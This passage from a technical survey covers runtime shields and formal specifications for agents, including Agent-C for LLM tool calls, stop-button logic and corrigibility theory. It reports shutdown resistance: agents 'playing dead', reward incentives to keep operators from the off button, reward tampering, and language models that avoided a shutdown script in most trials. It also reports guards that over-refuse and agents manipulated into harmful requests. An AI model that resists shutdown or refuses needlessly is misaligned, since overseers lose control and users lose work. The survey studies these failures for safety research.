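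At runtime, the shield counts how often the agent has passed up each live group and adjusts the policy's probabilities accordingly. If the policy gives action a the probability μ(a), its new weight is

- 0, if a is unsafe,
- μ(a) − γ · (number of times the agent has taken a in this state), if a is co-live, and
- μ(a) + γ · n, if a belongs to a live group, where n is the number of visits to the group's states since the agent last took one of its actions.

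Other actions keep the weight μ(a). The shield replaces negative weights with 0 and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then removes every action whose rescaled weight is at most a small threshold θ and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ controls how strongly the shield intervenes, and an operator can change it while the agent is running, for example when the battery is low.

Consider the courier that waits with probability 0.99 and delivers with probability 0.01. After n waits, the weights are 0.99 for waiting and 0.01 + γn for delivering, so the probability of another wait is 0.99/(1 + γn). This falls towards 0 as n grows, and once it is no larger than θ, the shield removes waiting altogether. The results for θ = 0.005 are:

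| γ | Average number of decisions until delivery | Delivery certain by decision |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 100 | never certain |
| 0.01 | 12.8 | 19,701 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 1,971 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 198 |

Anand and colleagues prove that every shielded policy with a positive γ follows the template. Runs that start in the winning region therefore satisfy the specification, including its liveness part. This guarantee holds on every run if the program treats chance as an opponent, and with probability 1 if chance remains random.

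For templates that contain only live groups, the proof also shows that the agent can pass up a group at most max(1, (1/θ − 1)/γ) times. For θ = 0.005 and γ = 0.1, this limit is 1,990, slightly more than the 1,970 waits that the courier can make. The limit applies to visits rather than time, so a courier that keeps driving away and rarely returns to Pending can take much longer to deliver.

A small γ keeps the agent close to its original behaviour. Anand and colleagues prove that, if every state is in the winning region, some choice of γ and θ brings the shielded policy's discounted reward as close as desired to the original policy's. A similar result holds for the average reward if the agent can also get from every state to every other and the specification requires it to visit certain states again and again. But the limit on delays is inversely proportional to γ, so staying closer to the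 original policy can mean longer waits.

Even this shield can leave an agent without actions if the developers are careless. If the policy assigns probability 1 to an unsafe action, all the weights may become 0. Anand and colleagues prevent this by first adding a small amount to every action's probability. The threshold θ must also be low enough to leave at least one action, since with four equally likely actions and θ = 0.3, the shield would remove all four.

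### The FactoryBot experiment

Anand and colleagues tested STARs on FactoryBot, a simulated robot that collects rewards on a grid with randomly placed walls. They generated 383 grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells and trained a policy on each to maximize the average reward. The shield then had to make the robot visit a target region infinitely often, a requirement that was not part of the training. The target was far from the rewards in 189 grids and close to them in the other 194. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

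For comparison, they made the robot visit the target by adding undirected randomness to the policy. Like the sampled courier, this robot meets its specification with probability 1, however rarely it reaches the target, so they measured how often it visited the target and how much reward it collected.

At similar average rewards, the robot with STARs visited the target much more often than the robot with added randomness. The robot with added randomness wandered around the grid and reached the target by accident, and its visits stayed very rare however much randomness was added. Raising γ made visits more frequent but reduced the reward, and both effects were stronger when the target was far away. The comparison included no other liveness shield because the tools closest to STARs were not accessible. Most of the evidence also comes from small grids for which the program had the complete layout.

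In a second test, they applied STARs to a simulated lunar lander. The original policy landed safely but not always on the landing pad, and the shield had to bring it to the pad. Since the lander's position and speed are continuous, they divided the possible values into a grid. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the grid represents the lander's motion.

### Runtime enforcement for language-model agents

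Agents built on large language models act by writing tool calls, such as a request to look up an order in a database. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks every tool call before it runs. Developers write rules in a small language with operators such as Before and After. A Before rule can require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening their order. An After rule can require the agent to close every file it opens, a requirement with the same form as R1.

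Agent-C records all tool calls and their results. When the model proposes a new call, a solver checks whether the record with that call added still has a finite continuation that satisfies all the rules. If it does, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call. With open-weight models, it can return to the last acceptable point in the text, but with models available only through an API, it has to request the whole call again.

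This check enforces Before rules completely, because a premature call breaks the rule at once and no continuation can repair it. An After rule can still be satisfied while the session is open, so the check never forces the agent to close the file. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C checks whether the session may end at that point. If a file is still open, the session ends anyway, with an error status. The proof that whole sessions comply with the rules covers only sessions that end without this status.

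The solver also looks only for some continuation, whereas a shield based on a game requires a strategy that works whatever the environment does. Suppose the agent must complete every refund it starts, and completing one requires a manager's approval. The solver accepts the start of the refund because the manager might approve. If the manager refuses, the agent cannot meet its obligation. In a game, starting the refund would already leave the winning region.

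If the model fails to produce an acceptable call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that records an error message, and the model tries again. The system's rules don't limit how many times in a row this can happen, so an agent can idle indefinitely without breaking a Before rule.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. They measured conformance, the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and utility, the percentage in which it both followed the policy and completed the task. Conformance was 100% for every model with Agent-C.

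| Tasks and model | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Shop, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Enforcing the rules didn't reduce the number of tasks completed properly, and for the weaker model it doubled that number. An agent that completes a task but breaks the policy gets no credit for utility, which partly explains why the unrestricted agents score lower. In 34 further tasks, a simulated customer tried to make the agent break the policy, for example by asking it to cancel somebody else's order. No attempt succeeded with Agent-C, while the unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful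 request in 29% of the shop tasks.

Other safeguards can prevent useful work. With DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, Qwen3-32B's conformance on the shop tasks rose from 37.7% to 77.1%, but its utility fell from 25.5% to 9.6%, a loss that measuring conformance alone would have missed.

Even with perfect conformance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed more than half of the airline tasks. The two measures do not separate these failures into mistakes, needless refusals and sessions in which the model found no acceptable call.

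Of the four shields, only STARs comes with a proof that the agent eventually does what the specification requires. The proof requires a finite model in which the agent can bring about that result. This condition rarely holds for a customer-service agent, because the customer may never supply an email address or the manager may never approve the refund. A liveness requirement for such an agent has to allow outcomes other than completion. R2, for example, can be satisfied by a stop instead of a delivery.

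## When stopping or refusing is the right outcome

R2 permits the operator to stop the courier before it delivers. Sometimes a specification has to require the robot to stop or refuse. An operator who presses a stop button expects the robot to halt, and a robot that receives a dangerous order should refuse it.

### A formula for the stop button

The courier's action stop combines the operator's press and the robot's shutdown in one step. To describe what may happen between them, we can replace stop with two actions: press, which the operator takes, and halt, which takes the robot to Off. The proposition off is true in Off and nowhere else. Two formulas then describe a shutdown:

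- G(press ⇒ F off): the robot eventually shuts down after every press.
- G(off ⇒ G off): a robot that has shut down stays off.

The safety property G(off ⇒ G off) matters because of a behaviour that Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) call "playing dead" in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles a safe state but that it can leave, such as a sleep mode from which the courier wakes by itself. If the model labels sleep mode as off, the courier violates G(off ⇒ G off) when it wakes.

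Playing dead also limits what one can infer from tests. Suppose that, in the tested MDP, every policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy that doesn't play dead and whose reward is within ε/2 of the best possible does so in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. If policies that play dead are included, an arbitrarily small change to the MDP can lead to policies that never shut down.

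G(press ⇒ F off) is too weak for a stop button because it requires only that the agent shut down at some point after the press. A robot that makes a thousand more deliveries before it halts satisfies the formula, and no finite log can show a violation, since the robot might still halt later. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own definition, which lets an agent resist shutdown for a while as long as it shuts down later. Calculating the probability of eventual shutdown doesn't help, because that probability is 1 even if the policy has only a small fixed chance of shutting down at each decision.

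The specification therefore needs a step bound:

G(press ⇒ F≤k off).

This is a safety property, so a violation can be detected in a log and a shield can enforce the property. The bound k must be long enough for the robot to brake and put down its load. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that one proposed shutdown design works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the transition to a safe state.

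Where chance may delay a shutdown, the requirement can include a probability, such as P≥0.999 [F≤5 off] in every state just after a press. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents a training method for such constraints. A reward describes the agent's mission, and a PCTL formula describes the norm it must respect. The algorithm looks for the highest-reward policy that satisfies the formula, though it may find only a local optimum. Because the norm is separate from the reward, extra deliveries cannot make up for a missed shutdown.

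### Declining an order

Now return to the original courier and give the robot an action decline, from Pending to Idle. (Earlier sections called this action refuse.) R2 then becomes

R4 = G(request ⇒ F(deliver ∨ decline ∨ stop)).

A robot that declines every order satisfies R4. It also passes the readiness test from the section on blocking, because it accepts each order before declining it.

To repair R4, the specification has to state when the robot may decline an order. Suppose orders can be ordinary, doubtful (such as a parcel close to the robot's weight limit) or forbidden (such as a parcel of fireworks). The model replaces request with three actions named after these kinds, each leading to its own version of Pending.

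| Order | What the robot must do unless stopped | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Deliver | G(ordinary ⇒ (¬decline) U (deliver ∨ stop)) |
| Doubtful | Deliver or decline | G(doubtful ⇒ F(deliver ∨ decline ∨ stop)) |
| Forbidden | Decline | G(forbidden ⇒ (¬deliver) U (decline ∨ stop)) |

A robot that declines every order now violates the specification as soon as it declines an ordinary one, and the violation appears in its log. A robot that waits forever while an order is open violates the formula for that kind of order.

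Whether the repair works depends on what classifies the orders. If the robot's own software does, the robot can decline every order by classifying them all as forbidden. Scales at the order hatch would be harder for the robot to influence. If the specification also accepts a low battery as a reason to decline, it should require the robot to recharge. Otherwise, a robot that never recharges can eventually decline every order.

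The formula for doubtful orders permits the robot to decline but does not ensure that it can. A robot with no decline action satisfies the formula by delivering. In *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, Zhu and De Giacomo (2022) study how to guarantee that ability. A duty is a task the agent must complete, while a right is a task it must remain able to complete if it chooses. In their example, a robot has a duty to clean several rooms and a right to recharge its battery on the way. They express both as LTLf formulas and construct a strategy that never enters a state from which the robot could no longer achieve both. Finding such a strategy has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary LTLf synthesis.

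### Whether the robot always accepts a stop

The operator needs a similar guarantee that the robot can still be stopped, and the formulas about press do not provide it. If the button's wire is loose and the robot never registers a press, G(press ⇒ F≤k off) holds trivially. The robot's runs look the same as those of a working robot whose operator never wanted to stop it.

Computation tree logic (CTL) can express possibility directly. Van Glabbeek defines a reactive version of it, with the same set B of blocking actions. The CTL formula AG EF off means that from every reachable state, some path leads to Off. That path may depend on the robot's choices as well as the operator's. A courier that can be stopped only in Idle satisfies the formula because it could always deliver its order first, even though nothing makes it do so.

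The readiness technique avoids this problem. We remove stop from B, leaving {request}, and require F stop. This assumes an operator who wants to stop the robot.

For the original courier, F stop fails under progress because the robot can alternate between accepting requests and delivering orders forever. Justness also allows this path, because stopping requires the robot and every request or delivery occupies it. F stop holds under weak fairness for stop, which excludes the path because stop is possible in both Idle and Pending but never occurs.

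But this assumption is as circular as weak fairness for deliver was, and it sets no limit on the delay.

A design that gives stop priority can replace the assumption. For example, the button can set a latch, a switch that stays down once pressed, which the controller checks before every step. When the latch is down, a shield masks every action except halt, and the robot accepts no more orders. Pressing the button uses only the latch, so nothing the robot does can interfere with a press as long as the controller's checks cannot delay it.

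| Claim | Progress | Justness | Weak fairness for stop or press |
|---|---|---|---|
| F stop, original courier | fails | fails | holds |
| F press, courier with a latch | fails | holds | holds |
| G(press ⇒ F off), courier with a latch | holds | holds | holds |

The first two rows assume B = {request}. In the last row, B also contains press, because the operator may never need the button. After a press, halt is the only possible action, so progress is enough to guarantee the shutdown. The shutdown happens at the robot's next step, which gives the required bound. Engineers can test both the latch and the shield.

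### How the off state affects incentives

A model with rewards needs an absorbing version of Off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines an action OFF that leads from every state to an absorbing state where the reward is always 0. If off labels this state, G(off ⇒ G off) holds by construction.

An agent that receives zero reward once it is off can have a reason to avoid or seek shutdown. If it expects a reward of 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.95, continuing is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 and being off is worth 0, so the agent gains by keeping its operator away from the off button. If the reward is instead −1 per step, continuing is worth −20 and the agent does best to switch itself off immediately. Martin and colleagues proposed an agent of this second kind in 2016, which Gunter and colleagues describe as fairly safe but not very useful. According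 to *The Law of Stop*, Conitzer (2026) nevertheless proposes building agents whose main goal is to be switched off.

Nayebi's work concerns corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction and shutdown. Following Soares and colleagues (2015), he lists five criteria. A corrigible agent

- shuts down when asked,
- does not prevent people from pressing the button,
- does not cause the button to be pressed,
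- creates only agents that also respect shutdown commands, and
- otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

Nayebi proves that maximizing a single discounted reward cannot meet all five criteria across a certain class of models. These models include an OFF action and catastrophic states that still earn a positive reward. The agent can also tamper with its rewards, permanently replacing them with a constant more than twice as large as any normal reward.

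Nayebi's alternative combines five utilities. In order of weight, they cover deference to the human, access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. In a one-round game, the agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. Deference contributes +1 for waiting and −1 for either other choice. If the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy waits, as expected when the utility with the largest weight directly rewards waiting. More usefully for learning agents, Nayebi also shows that the probability of failure in this game is at most proportional to the errors in the learned utilities and in planning.

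### Conditions that compare runs

LTL can require an agent to shut down when asked, but it cannot require that the agent have no incentive to avoid being asked. An LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time, while an incentive depends on how the agent values alternative runs.

Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability in *Human Control* (2023) as a combination of obedience, ensured vigilance and caution. They write obedience as

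P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where π is the agent's policy, H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the agent shuts down. The expression do(H = 0) stands for an intervention that makes the human request shutdown, whatever they would otherwise have done. A weaker version, P^π(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, considers only requests that the human actually makes. An agent that talks people out of every request satisfies the weaker version without ever having to obey.

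The weaker version requires that runs with a shutdown request but no shutdown have probability 0, so an LTL formula can describe those runs. Obedience also covers requests that would never occur under the policy. A model checker can test something similar if the model lets the operator press the button in every state. Removing stop from B also assumes a request, whether or not one would occur.

Ensured vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever the expected utility of letting the agent continue is negative. Caution, in Nayebi's version, means that immediate shutdown has a non-negative expected value. Together with obedience, these conditions guarantee that the human does not lose on average, although *Human Control* notes that they still allow some forms of manipulation.

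In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) restates the problem relative to specified circumstances C, in which an agent must shut down when requested and must not try to prevent such requests. It must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Unlike Thornley's earlier formulation, this one allows an agent to encourage a shutdown request, which may be desirable if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

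| Requirement | What it concerns | Can LTL express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down when asked in circumstances C | Each run | Yes: G((press ∧ C) ⇒ F≤k off), if the model records C at each press |
| Stay off | Each run | Yes: G(off ⇒ G off) |
| Obey any request that might be made | Actual and hypothetical requests | Only for requests that the model's runs contain |
| Don't try to prevent requests | What would have happened otherwise | No, but LTL can forbid known methods |
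| Ensured vigilance and caution | Expected utilities | No |
| Otherwise pursue goals competently | Other policies the agent might follow | No |

In Thornley's model of the shutdown button, as Thorstad describes it, the probability of a press is g if the agent leaves the button alone, a lower value f if it tries to prevent a press, and a higher value h if it presses the button itself. If none of these probabilities is 1, a run without a press is possible in all three cases, so such a run doesn't show that the agent tried to prevent one. A specification can forbid a known method of prevention, such as cutting the button's wire, with G ¬cut. To detect other methods, a developer could compare the probability of a press under the trained policy with its probability under a policy that leaves the button alone.

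Thornley proves, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, that the agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it has the opposite preference. He has since proposed agents that compare only histories of the same length, so that they have no reason to accept a loss in order to run longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this can reduce performance, and argues that such agents act as if they were certain to continue after a shutdown command even when the chance is very small.

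The requirement that testers can check most directly is that a model shuts down when asked, since a single run can refute it. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which thirteen language models solved a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test on three leading models, researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance by also explaining how to comply, so unclear instructions may account for much of it. Schlatter and colleagues used one harmless task, so their results provide little evidence about what the models would do when more is at stake.

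### Requiring AI systems to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) would require every AI system to halt, whether or not anyone presses a stop button. They start from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether their input–output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

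This application of the theorem assumes a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output for a given input. If a verifier could determine, for any program, whether the judge would approve all its outputs, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code. The program would produce an output the judge rejects if the verifier approved it, and only outputs the judge approves otherwise. The verifier would be wrong about this program in either case, so no such verifier can exist.

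The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but not proofs about particular programs. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from components with proven properties. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A finite MDP with a finite-memory policy gives a finite Markov chain. A model checker can compute the probability that such a chain satisfies any given LTL formula, so verification is decidable even if the runs never end.

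Melo and colleagues anticipate the objection that real computers have finite memory. A computer with M bits has 2ᴹ states, and they reply that checking it would take a much larger computer, which would itself need checking. This argument is about resources, and time is a greater constraint than memory. To find out whether a deterministic program halts on a given input, one can simulate it and count its steps. If it is still running after 2ᴹ steps, it has repeated a state and will never halt. The simulation and the counter together need only about 2M bits, but 2ᴹ steps may take far too long.

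Checking a program can take too much computation even if the program always halts. If its inputs have L bits, one can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output, but 100 bits already require about 10³⁰ runs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that such a check is intractable.

If inputs can have any length, the problem remains undecidable even for programs that always halt. For any program Q, we can write a second program that, on input n, runs Q for n steps and produces a bad output if Q has halted by then and a good one otherwise. The second program always halts, but deciding whether all its outputs are good would also decide whether Q ever halts, which no general method can do.

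Nayebi limits the period that a claim covers rather than the agent's lifetime. He proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent, after an attacker has modified it, will ever violate corrigibility. But an auditor can certify safety over a fixed finite horizon in randomized polynomial time. The certificate doesn't cover anything the agent does after that horizon.

Melo and colleagues are particularly concerned with agents that call a language model in a loop. Each call ends after a maximum number of tokens, but the loop may continue forever. They suggest a global step counter, or a parameter inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state. The final state may consist of a small set of states that the system can move among but never leave, so their definition of halting includes some kinds of idling.

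They also propose a utility U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time until it exceeds every possible reward. Unlike a counter, which stops the system whatever its goals are, the cost works only if the system maximizes U. The cost can also make the system stop too soon. If a delivery is worth 10 and takes twelve steps at a cost of 1 each, stopping immediately yields more utility than delivering.

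An agent that is guaranteed to halt can still produce a bad result. A courier agent whose counter runs out on a staircase may block the way with its parcel undelivered, and a heating controller with a fixed number of steps may halt in winter. Melo and colleagues accept that halting does not guarantee alignment and note that the same methods could produce a provably misaligned system.

The proposed filter for systems that halt checks each output with the judge and replaces any rejected output with one known to be acceptable. It works like a post-posed shield, and its guarantee is only as good as the judge. A judge that accepts refusal of any input would approve a system that refuses every input, just as a courier that declines every order satisfies R4.
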